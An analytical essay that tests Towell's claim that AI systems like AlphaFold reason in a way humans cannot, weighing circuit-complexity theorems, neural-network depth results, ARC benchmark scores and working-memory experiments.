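# Whether AI Systems Reason in Ways Humans Cannot, or Only Faster

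## The claim and the background needed to judge it

AI systems now produce results in biology, mathematics and board games that people had tried and failed to produce. One explanation is that the systems are only faster, doing in hours what people could also do given enough time and patience. Another is that some of these systems reason in a way people cannot, because they relate hundreds or thousands of variables to one another at once, while a person has to work through a few at a time. The usual example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. How far people can check such systems depends partly on which explanation is right. People can in principle audit a faster version of their own reasoning by going through it slowly, but it is much less clear how they could check a different kind of reasoning.

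François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, set off one version of this dispute with a short post online. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio describes how efficiently a system turns experience into the ability to handle situations it has never met. The bound means that intelligence cannot grow without limit, which Chollet compared to a ball that can get only so round. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) had already proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows.

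In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell quotes the post and calls it mostly wrong. Towell says Chollet also believes that people are already close to the bound, but the quoted passage doesn't say so. Chollet does say that machines' advantages in speed, working memory and recall are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell's reply is a personal essay and reports no experiments, but it is useful because Towell explicitly states a claim that is usually only suggested. The blogging site Hashnode dates the essay 10 April, probably 2026.

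Towell's opening objection is weaker than Towell takes it to be. It rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, a result in computer science that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Towell infers that human intelligence must be poor at whatever evolution did not test. Chollet had used the same theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that no intelligence is truly general, and a reply to that essay also counts against Towell's argument. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out that "all possible problems" includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future.

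MIRI's illustration uses coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails the chance is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule converges on any fixed bias, but it ignores order. If the flips endlessly repeat heads, tails, tails, its estimate for heads settles at one third, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty. Expecting the pattern to continue is a disadvantage only in a world where patterns break off as often as they continue, and nobody lives in such a world. One reasoner can therefore outperform another on practically every problem either will ever meet. The theorem doesn't settle whether human reasoning has a serious blind spot, and Towell needs a more specific argument to show that it does.

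### Towell's argument in seven steps

Towell does have such an argument, although the essay does not number its steps. In order, they are:

1. People can relate only a few items to one another at a time. Towell puts the number at seven, plus or minus two.
2. Notebooks and databases add storage but do not lift this limit. Someone who has written down 500 variables still has to think about them a few at a time.
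3. Some problems have structure that exists only in the whole, and anyone who splits such a problem into small parts loses it.
4. Protein structure is such a problem, which is why people failed at it for decades, even with supercomputers.
5. AlphaFold solved it by considering all parts of the protein together.
6. AlphaFold therefore differs from people in kind, and not only in speed.
7. People cannot follow its reasoning.

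Towell says AlphaFold has a "compositional depth" that people lack. The term conflates width, the number of variables that a single step of reasoning relates to one another, with serial depth, the length of a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Nearly all of Towell's examples, such as 500 variables compared with seven, concern width.

Towell then concludes from step 7 that people will be unable to steer a general AI whose reasoning they cannot follow. This conclusion depends on all seven steps and on the assumption that a general AI would resemble AlphaFold in the relevant respect.

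### What would count against each step

Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and experiments could refute it by showing that people can relate many more items in one step without first learning to group several into a familiar unit. Towell's essay also creates a difficulty for the claim. It describes a "pattern engine" beneath conscious thought that works in parallel and has no sharp limit on the complexity of the patterns it can learn. This engine recognises faces and gives an experienced mechanic the feeling that a motor is about to fail. If that is right, people already do wide computation, and the limit of seven applies to deliberate thought that a person can put into words. The difference between AlphaFold and humans then starts to look like the difference between pattern recognition and explicit reasoning, both of which people have.

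Step 2 depends on what counts as a tool. A notebook only stores information, but a graph turns a thousand pairs of numbers into a shape people can see at a glance, and a computer program can relate the variables itself. Cases in which people using diagrams, algebra or programs reliably handled dependencies among far more than seven variables would be evidence against step 2. Towell could reply that the tool did the reasoning in those cases, and the disagreement would then be partly about where a person's reasoning ends.

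Other people are also a tool of this sort. MIRI cites the game in which Garry Kasparov, the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. This fits the view that many people communicating through slow speech do not amount to one larger mind. But it is weak evidence, since Kasparov was also a better player than any of them.

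Step 3 uses two terms from probability. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take. A marginal does the same for only some of the variables, ignoring the rest. Suppose someone flips two fair coins and then places a third so that the number of heads is even. Four of the eight combinations each have a probability of one quarter, and the other four never occur. Yet in the marginal of any two coins, all four combinations are equally likely, as if the coins were unconnected. The rule appears only in the joint distribution of all three. If someone flips 499 coins and places a 500th by the same rule, even the marginal of any 499 doesn't reveal the rule.

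Step 3 is true as mathematics, but the coins show a gap in Towell's argument. A person can check whether a row of 500 coins obeys the rule by walking along it and remembering only whether the count of heads so far is odd or even. Each step relates two items. Finding the rule from sample rows alone is harder, but a person who suspects a rule of that general type can find it from a little over 500 rows by the schoolbook method of eliminating unknowns. This is slow by hand, but no single operation combines more than two values. Towell wrongly treats "invisible in any seven variables" as equivalent to "unsolvable seven variables at a time". For the argument to work, the structure must also resist serial decomposition, which means splitting the problem into small parts, working through them in order and combining the results. If a procedure of that kind solved one of Towell's own examples, that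 example would no longer support the argument.

The main example is the protein. A protein is a chain of small molecules, the amino acids, and biologists call each link in the chain a residue. Living things use about twenty kinds. A typical protein has a few hundred residues; Towell writes of thousands, which only the largest have. In the cell most of these chains fold up into a particular shape, and the arrangement of the atoms in space is the protein's structure. It matters because the shape largely fixes what the protein can attach to and what it does. Reading the sequence of residues is cheap, whereas measuring the structure, for instance by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays from it, can take months or years. Hence the wish to calculate the structure from the sequence. (Towell calls this problem "protein folding", but folding is strictly the physical process, and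 AlphaFold predicts where the process ends.)

Step 4 makes two claims about this problem, and either could be wrong without the other. The first is that protein structure does not break into small pieces. A method that recovered structures from the relations between pairs or small groups of residues would be evidence against it. The second is that people failed for this reason. Evidence of another sufficient cause, such as missing data or too little computing power, would count against this claim. The amount of work a problem requires can easily be mistaken for width. A chain of 500 residues contains about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ different groups of seven, and a person who examined one group every second would need about 47 million years to examine them all. Unaided people would therefore fail even if every clue to the structure were inside a group of seven, so we can't tell from their failure alone whether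 the cause was width or the amount of work.

Judging step 5 requires knowing roughly what AlphaFold is. It is a neural network, a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the formula's outputs match known examples. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes such models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". The formula consists of layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. A forward pass is one run from input to output through the fixed number of layers.

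Many networks, including AlphaFold, also use attention. In an attention layer, the network compares each item of its input (such as a word or a residue) with every other item, gives each pair a weight, and updates each item with a weighted mixture of the rest. In a remark collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet stresses that the network computes all these pairwise interactions together instead of taking one item at a time. For 500 items, a single layer makes 250,000 comparisons. The phrase "considering all residues together" is fair in that each residue's update draws on all of them, but loose in that each comparison involves only two.

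A full table of the joint distribution for 500 variables with only two values each would have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ entries, which no computer could store, so the description cannot mean that the network uses the whole distribution. Whatever AlphaFold has learned must be far more compact. Evidence that AlphaFold builds its answer gradually from relations among a few residues at a time would count against step 5, as would evidence that much of the answer was already present in the data it receives along with the sequence.

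Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text a small piece at a time, with one forward pass for each piece. Developers have trained them to write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, while they solve a problem. Because the model reads this text back, later passes can build on earlier results. The model does many calculations in parallel within each pass, but the passes run one after another. "AI" therefore covers more than one way of reasoning, and what holds for AlphaFold may not hold for a chatbot.

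Step 6 depends on what "kind" means. Two minds might differ in kind because they follow different procedures, or because one reaches results the other could not reach in any feasible amount of time. A difference in speed is the same procedure completed in less time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws much the same distinction between quality superintelligence and speed superintelligence. Feasibility matters because a person with a pencil could in principle carry out every multiplication in a forward pass, but a trillion multiplications at one a second would take nearly 32,000 years. It would count against step 6 if people had a comparable procedure of their own and lacked only the time to complete it.

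An unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses would not establish step 6. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking all minds on a single scale and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. That supports the title of Towell's essay but does not address whether the superhuman abilities come from width.

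Step 7 concerns the reasoning, not the result. Towell grants that people can check AlphaFold's answer by crystallising the protein. The step would be weakened if researchers could extract a principle from such a network and people then understood and used it. Repeated failure to do so would support the step, but only weakly, because people might still succeed later.

### The ARC scores

Towell accepts evidence from Chollet's side that people score about 85% on ARC and AI systems score significantly lower, but this is out of date. An ARC puzzle in the original format consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how well a system handles novelty rather than how much it has memorised. OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% on the first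 version in December 2024, as Willison noted. Chollet has since described that version as the "simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible".

Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed low for longer. In 2025 the news site The Decoder reported scores of 0% for models such as GPT-4.5 and 1 to 2% for o3. It described the test as one of "compositional generalization", the ability to combine known concepts in new ways, which is not Towell's compositional depth in either sense. Scores have risen steeply since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a contest for offline systems, held by the foundation that runs the tests, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

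ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, with no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need when they first play the game, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize runs the test in two ways. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", it can also use its reasoning from earlier moves.

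| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

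According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is awkward for Chollet, because efficiency of this kind is close to what he equates with intelligence. However, the count leaves out the enormous amount of text and other data the model learned from before its first game, and Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge into account. The score also stops at 100%, so it can't show how much room there is above people. Chollet's bound may well exist, and people may even be near it. But the gap on ARC, which Towell counted as the evidence for this view, has closed.

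The ARC-AGI-3 scores also weaken part of Towell's argument. Towell concedes that people have better sample efficiency, but presents it as one half of a trade-off in which the narrow bottleneck of conscious thought makes people good at abstraction and bad at wide problems. A machine that matches people at abstraction, and is also as wide as Towell believes, would show that machines are not bound by this trade-off. The scores do not affect steps 3 to 5, because people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, and a test that people can pass in full cannot reveal a width that people lack.

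How the machines solved the games matters more to Towell's argument than the fact that they did. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of its state. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses about a game in short batches of actions and writes confirmed rules, discarded hypotheses and reusable scripts into files. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. A careful person with a notebook would use similar methods. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, which suggests that longer reasoning helped, whatever the width of each step.

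The results can be used to argue both for and against step 2. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games with no change to the network, so an external tool accounted for most of the gain, much as Chollet would expect. But models that could keep only their notes did markedly worse than models that kept their reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. Once GPT-5.6 Sol retained its reasoning and could condense long histories, it finished all six levels. Towell could take this as a sign that notes lose something essential, but it may equally mean that the models took poor notes.

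## Width, depth and amount of computation

Towell credits AI systems with "500-variable compositional depth" and describes a person with a notebook as relating variables "7 at a time, serially". Both numbers measure width, which is how many variables are related at once. They don't measure serial depth (how many steps have to follow one another) or the amount of computation (how many steps there are altogether). We can't tell from Towell's phrase which mind is deeper, because one that relates only two things at a time but takes a million steps in sequence might be deeper than a very wide one that stops after a single step.

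Computer scientists already keep these quantities apart. They study circuits, which are networks of small operations (gates) in which the output of one gate can serve as an input to others. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, give the usual definitions. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which is the amount of computation. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is serial depth. Width corresponds to fan-in, the number of inputs that a single gate takes. (Engineers who build neural networks also use "width" for the number of neurons in a layer, which is something else.)

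### Adding 512 numbers

Suppose someone adds 512 numbers by keeping a running total. Each addition turns two numbers into one, so the sum takes 511 additions. Each addition depends on the total from the one before, so the serial depth is also 511.

Suppose instead that 256 people each receive two of the numbers. In the first round they produce 256 sums. In the second round half of them add those sums in pairs, leaving 128, and after nine rounds one number remains. The group has still done 511 additions (256 + 128 + 64 and so on down to 1), but the serial depth has fallen from 511 to 9. One person following the same scheme would need 511 turns, but the serial depth would still be 9, because it depends on the procedure and not on the time taken. No step in either procedure relates more than two numbers.

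| Procedure | Width | Additions or group sums | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 2 | 511 | 511 |
| Pairs in parallel | 2 | 511 | 9 |
| Groups of eight in parallel | 8 | 73 | 3 |
| All at once | 512 | 1 | 1 |

Extra width helps here, but only by making the work modestly faster. Adding 500 numbers would take one step for a mind that could add them all at once and 84 steps for a mind that could add only seven at a time.

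As with the row of 500 coins, the result depends on every item even though no step relates more than two. Towell stresses that each residue in a protein influences the others in ways that depend on all the rest. This may well be true, but it means only that the answer depends on every residue, and we can't infer from that alone how many residues a single step must relate at once.

### Every function on bits breaks into two-input steps

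Towell could reply that addition is too easy an example. The essay describes the interactions in a protein as "non-linear and non-decomposable", whereas adding 1 to any number on the list adds 1 to the total. But non-linearity alone is no obstacle, since multiplication is non-linear and 512 numbers can be multiplied in the same nine rounds of pairs. Non-decomposability would be an obstacle, but a basic theorem rules it out, at least in the strict sense, for anything a digital computer can handle.

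The theorem is about bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer stores all its data. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019), a textbook chapter on circuits, proves that a single two-input operation, NAND, is enough to compute every function from a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. One of the chapter's examples is the majority of three votes. The outcome depends on all three votes, but a clerk who looks at two things at a time can work it out. The clerk checks whether A and B both voted yes, whether A and C did, and whether B and C did, then takes two more steps to check whether any of the three answers is yes. Each of these five steps takes a few NANDs.

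*Lecture 3* (Rao, 2021), a set of university course notes, gives a method for building a circuit for any function. A function of n bits can be written as a table with one row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. The method splits this table into the rows where the last bit is 0 and the rows where it is 1. The circuit computes an answer from each half, then uses four NANDs to select the answer that matches the last bit. Each half is itself a table for n − 1 bits, so it can be split in the same way, until the tables cover only one bit.

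Any computation on bits can therefore be decomposed into small steps in principle. The decomposition loses nothing, because the circuit gives the right answer for every input. Towell's claim that "the serial decomposition loses information" is true of someone who studies small groups of variables in isolation, but not of someone who passes the results of small steps on to later steps.

Serial depth also stays manageable. With enough gates working in parallel, the selection method needs about two rounds per bit, so every function of 500 bits has a circuit with a depth of about 1,000 or less. (A function that depends on all 500 bits needs at least nine rounds, since eight rounds of two-input gates can draw on only 256 inputs.) The obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of bits because every split doubles the number of tables.

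### Most functions are out of reach for everyone

For most functions, no cleverer method avoids the doubling, as Claude Shannon showed in *Synthesis of Switching Circuits* (1949). Shannon counted the electrical contacts in telephone relays, but his argument also applies to two-input gates, and Rao gives it in that form.

The idea is to compare the number of functions with the number of small circuits. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a function with a one-bit output assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. That is 256 functions for three bits and over four billion for five. Specifying a circuit with s gates means choosing, for each gate, one of three operations and the sources of its two inputs, so there are fewer than (4s²)ˢ such circuits. If s is 2ⁿ/4n, these circuits can compute only a fraction 1/2^(2ⁿ⁻²) of the functions. Almost every function of n bits therefore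 needs more than 2ⁿ/4n steps. An improved version of the table method needs only a fixed multiple of 2ⁿ/n steps, so 2ⁿ/n is correct to within a constant factor.

For n = 30, 2ⁿ/4n is about nine million steps. A laptop can do that many in a moment, while a person doing one step a second without sleep would take more than three months. For n = 500, it is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴⁷ steps. A machine that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps.

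Greater width would help little. The same kind of count shows that a mind able to apply any function to any 250 of the 500 bits in a single step would still need about 10⁷⁵ steps to compute most functions of all 500. Computing an arbitrary dependence among 500 variables is therefore as infeasible as storing the full table of their joint distribution. AlphaFold finishes running on an ordinary computer, so the function it computes must be among the tiny minority that have short decompositions.

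Shannon noticed that this minority includes nearly everything engineers want. Relays in telephone exchanges carried seven or eight contacts on average, and hardly any had more than twenty, although the counting argument suggested they would need enormous numbers. Shannon's main explanation was that most useful circuits break into many small ones. For example, if a function of 20 variables depends on them only through two intermediate results, each computed from ten of the variables, Shannon's general limit drops from roughly 105,000 contacts to about 820.

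One result in the same article seems to favour Towell. Shannon proved that almost no functions split in this way, with some group of variables affecting the answer only through a single yes-or-no result. But a function that doesn't split this way can still be easy to compute. In a majority vote among 501 people, for example, no yes-or-no summary of the first hundred ballots is enough to settle the outcome later, because the exact number of yes votes matters. A running count is enough, and people handle numbers well. The problems Towell calls non-decomposable may be so only in this sense.

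### What neural networks gain from layers

The work on circuits shows that anything computable in practice has a short decomposition. It does not show whether neural networks succeed by using one or by taking in many variables together in some way that makes decomposition unnecessary. Research on why networks need many layers is directly relevant to this question.

Multiplication is the simplest case. A neuron in a network computes a weighted sum and then applies a fixed non-linear function, so it cannot multiply two inputs directly. A network can multiply them indirectly, because the product of two numbers is a quarter of the difference between the square of their sum and the square of their difference. For 3 and 5 that is (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Four neurons can produce the squares to any desired accuracy. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) compares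 two ways of extending this to n numbers. One is a tree that multiplies the numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. It needs about 4n neurons. The other is a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between the input and the output, in which each neuron reads all n numbers. This layer needs 2ⁿ neurons, one for every way of putting plus and minus signs in front of the numbers. For 32 numbers the tree needs about 128 neurons (the paper prints 160, though its own formula gives 128), and the single layer needs 4,294,967,296.

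Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, proved that a network with one hidden layer still needs exponentially many neurons when it only has to come arbitrarily close to the right product across a fixed range of inputs, and extended the result to sums of a moderate number of such products. They also showed how quickly the number of neurons needed falls as the network gains layers. Multiplying 20 numbers takes 1,048,576 neurons with one hidden layer. With two, their construction can multiply five groups of four and then combine the five results, which takes 5 × 16 + 32 = 112 neurons. They then trained networks of different shapes to predict the product of 20 random numbers between 0 and 2, and the shapes that learned to do it well were roughly those the theory predicted.

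This is close to the opposite of what Towell's picture would suggest. The single-layer network takes in all the numbers at once and does very badly at the task, while the layered network does well with neurons that each read very few numbers. These proofs assume that the wide neurons can only compute a weighted sum and apply a nonlinear function to it. A hypothetical neuron that multiplied 32 numbers directly would need no layers. But actual networks consist of the limited kind of neuron, so the result applies to them.

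Looking beyond multiplication, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that deep networks succeed because they exploit compositional sparsity. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions, each of which depends on at most a small fixed number of variables, and the number of simpler functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. In the proof, they imagine a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and lay out its whole history as a circuit. Each step depends only on the machine's internal state and a few nearby symbols, so every gate needs only a few inputs. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists GPT-5 as co-author, puts the number of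 inputs at three or fewer and replaces each gate with a small piece of neural network.

Depth can greatly reduce the number of adjustable numbers a network needs. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result on approximating a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within an error ε. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ adjustable numbers, whereas a deep network whose connections match the function's decomposition needs on the order of dε⁻². For 500 variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the shallow network may need 10⁵⁰⁰ and the deep one 50,000.

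The theorem that efficient computation implies sparsity nearly restates the fact that computers are built from small gates. It therefore covers AlphaFold, but it would also cover any other program that finishes in reasonable time, including one that worked in a way no person could recognise. The savings go to a network whose wiring already matches the decomposition, and nobody gives a network that wiring when the decomposition is unknown. Danhofer and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether ordinary training finds such a structure. A function can have a short decomposition that is very hard to learn from examples, a problem that also matters for proteins. Danhofer and colleagues also mention other explanations, including one in which the output depends on only a few weighted sums of all the inputs. Such a network would start with a very wide step, although each weighted sum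 is only a long series of multiplications and additions.

There is some direct evidence that networks form intermediate results. Danhofer and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model formed an internal representation of Texas before giving the answer, Austin. This shows that a network can use an intermediate step rather than go straight from input to output, but one short chain of reasoning in one language model is only slight support for a theory about all deep networks.

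### What counts as one step

AlphaFold's attention layers look like the best candidates for truly wide steps, because each residue's update draws on all the others. Yuan and colleagues describe attention as a round of broadcasting. For a protein with 500 residues, such a step appears to have a width of 500.

But each comparison involves only two residues, and the network makes it by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The network then computes a weighted mixture, which is the addition problem again and takes nine rounds of adding pairs. The update has a width of 500 if we count it as one step, and a width of two if we count each arithmetic operation as a step.

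So width depends on what we count as a step, and any comparison between people and machines has to count steps the same way for both. Towell counts a person's steps as conscious thoughts and the network's as something like whole layers. If we counted individual operations instead, AlphaFold would have a width of two, while a single brain cell, which typically receives thousands of connections from others, would have a width of thousands. Neither way of counting is simply correct, but the contrast between seven and 500 comes partly from counting a person's steps one way and the network's another.

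### What a defender can still say

A defender of Towell can accept all this and reply that decomposition in principle is no help to anyone. There are two separate complaints here. One is about quantity: a calculation may consist entirely of two-input steps and still have far too many of them for a person to carry out. Everyone should accept this, but on its own it gives Towell only a machine that does more of the same kind of work in the time available. (Whether an unbridgeable difference in speed deserves to count as a difference in kind is a further question.)

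The other complaint is that even if the steps are small and few enough to follow, the intermediate results might mean nothing to the person following them. The two multiplication networks show how this can happen. In the tree, every intermediate result is the product of some of the inputs, so a person can say what it is, check it and reuse it. In the single-layer network, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to an arbitrary sum such as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅, and its output contributes to the answer only in combination with those of all the other neurons. A person who had seen only the single-layer network might reasonably conclude that nobody could understand how the answer came about, but would be wrong, because the tree computes the same function in steps a person can understand.

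The theorems about sparsity do not answer this complaint. A blog post by the Poggio Lab includes "how interpretability can arise" among the things that sparse compositionality explains. Sparse compositionality may be part of the explanation, since small parts are easier to examine than large ones, but the theorem guarantees only that each part has few inputs, not that it computes anything a biologist would have a name for. Danhofer and colleagues also point out that one function can have many decompositions, and that nobody knows what determines which one a network learns. A network might learn an unintelligible decomposition even when an intelligible one exists, and some functions may have no intelligible decomposition.

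Towell's claim is more plausible and easier to test when put in these terms. Protein structure, at least in the form AlphaFold predicts, can be worked out in steps, because AlphaFold does so every time it runs. The claim depends on whether any route from sequence to structure has few enough steps for people with ordinary tools to follow, and whether they could use the intermediate results.

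## How many things a person can relate at once

Towell's figure for people, seven plus or minus two, comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which is about other limits. Later experiments that tested how many items people can relate in a single step put the number at four or fewer, so Towell's figure is too high. The limit applies only to deliberate reasoning about unfamiliar material, and it matters much less when people have a pencil or a computer.

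### What Miller and Cowan counted

Much of Miller's evidence concerns absolute judgment, which means identifying a stimulus without another to compare it with. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to say which one in a numbered set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with fourteen they made many mistakes. Miller expressed such results in bits, where one bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely options and each further bit doubles the number of options. The listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six pitches apart. Tasters could distinguish about four concentrations of salt, and observers between 10 and 15 positions of a pointer along a line. The average over all such experiments was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

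The article's other seven is the memory span, the number of digits people can repeat after hearing them once. Miller saw no good reason to think one mechanism explained both numbers, and suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Neither number measures how many things a person can relate at once.

Psychologists have since lowered the memory figure too. Someone who hears a telephone number tends to group the digits and repeat them silently, and both habits help them recall more digits without increasing the number of separate units they can hold in memory. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many kinds of evidence and concluded that the limit is three to five chunks. A chunk is several items that a person has learned to treat as one. In a later experiment, Cowan and Zhijian Chen taught people some words in pairs, then had them repeat the word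 "the" throughout each trial to prevent silent rehearsal. People remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or learned pairs, so they remembered about twice as many words when the words were paired.

Remembering four words is different from relating them, as Towell insists, and there is good evidence for the distinction. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word chosen at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had read but had lost track of which word went where. Oberauer concludes that working memory, the mental workspace for information in current use, is limited in how many temporary links it can maintain.

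Psychologists agree that the capacity is small but disagree about why. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, counts at least seven competing accounts of the limit, including a fixed number of slots, a limited shared resource, and interference between similar memories.

### Experiments on relating

Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, tried to measure directly how many things a person can relate at once. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed counting the entities a person has to relate in one step instead of the items they have to store. "An elephant is larger than a mouse" relates two entities. Working out that Bob is taller than Peter from "Bob is taller than Tom" and "Tom is taller than Peter" requires relating three. This count is close to what width means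 here, so Halford's experiments test Towell's first premise better than Miller's do.

Such experiments are difficult because people break complicated problems into easier ones without being asked. Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, therefore used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. Suppose tasters scoring cakes out of ten give fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Freshness adds one point for chocolate and four for carrot. The three-point gap between these effects is a two-way interaction. If the gap were three points for iced cakes and one for plain cakes, there would be a three-way interaction among freshness, flavour and icing. A fourth variable could change that difference, and a fifth could change how much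 the fourth matters.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had to complete a written description so that it matched the graphs. Every variable had two values, so each additional variable doubled the number of bars, from 4 for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one. To separate the difficulty of relating variables from the difficulty of reading many bars, the experimenters compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that also had eight bars in total, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

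In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants became less confident. On five-way interactions they did no better than chance. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The paper concludes that four variables are about the most a person can process together. This was a single small study with one type of problem, but the participants were experts, and less practised people would presumably have done worse.

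A more recent experiment suggests that even four may be too many. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, showed people bar graphs of only four or six values, each for 15 seconds, and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Every graph contained something improbable. In one, a phone battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls. 58% of viewers missed this when other bars separated the relevant ones, and 32% missed it when the relevant bars were side by side. In another, a burger with fries had fewer calories than the burger alone, which 54% missed when the bars were separated and 24% missed when they were side by side. Boger and Franconeri cite a model in which people can judge only one relationship between two objects at a time.

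The viewers had no particular question to answer, so the experiment measured what people notice, not the most they could relate if they tried. But it suggests that Halford's participants may have managed the four-way problems by serial decomposition, making one comparison after another and keeping the results in mind until they ran out of room. Each conscious step would then have a width of only two. That would make the difference in width between people and AlphaFold larger than Towell says, but it would also weaken Towell's inference that narrow steps make problems unsolvable, since people would have solved the harder problems this way.

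Wide layers do not guarantee a good result on Halford's measure either. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, three language models from late 2025. In one task, the models received aligned genetic sequences and a family tree, and had to say whether distantly related organisms had acquired the same pattern independently, and if so which ones. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such organisms to 1% with 25. Accuracy declined similarly on number puzzles, and letting the models write up to four times as much while working on some of these puzzles raised it by only two or three percentage points. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. But they do show that a network can compare every item with every other in each layer and still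 fail when a problem requires it to relate 25 things.

### Chunks and perception

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (2010), in *Relational knowledge*, apply the limit of four only to reasoning about relations, which they separate from association and automatic processes. They write that people handle anything more complex by splitting it into steps taken one at a time (serial decomposition) or by grouping several elements into one (chunking).

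Speed is a simple example of a chunk, because it combines a distance and a time. Someone comparing the speeds of two cars has to handle two numbers instead of four. But to say what would happen if one journey took twice as long, they have to separate the distance and the time again. Halford and his co-authors acknowledge that chunking makes some relations inaccessible. Towell could fairly point out that a chunk helps only if the relations hidden inside it don't matter to the problem, and with an unfamiliar problem nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

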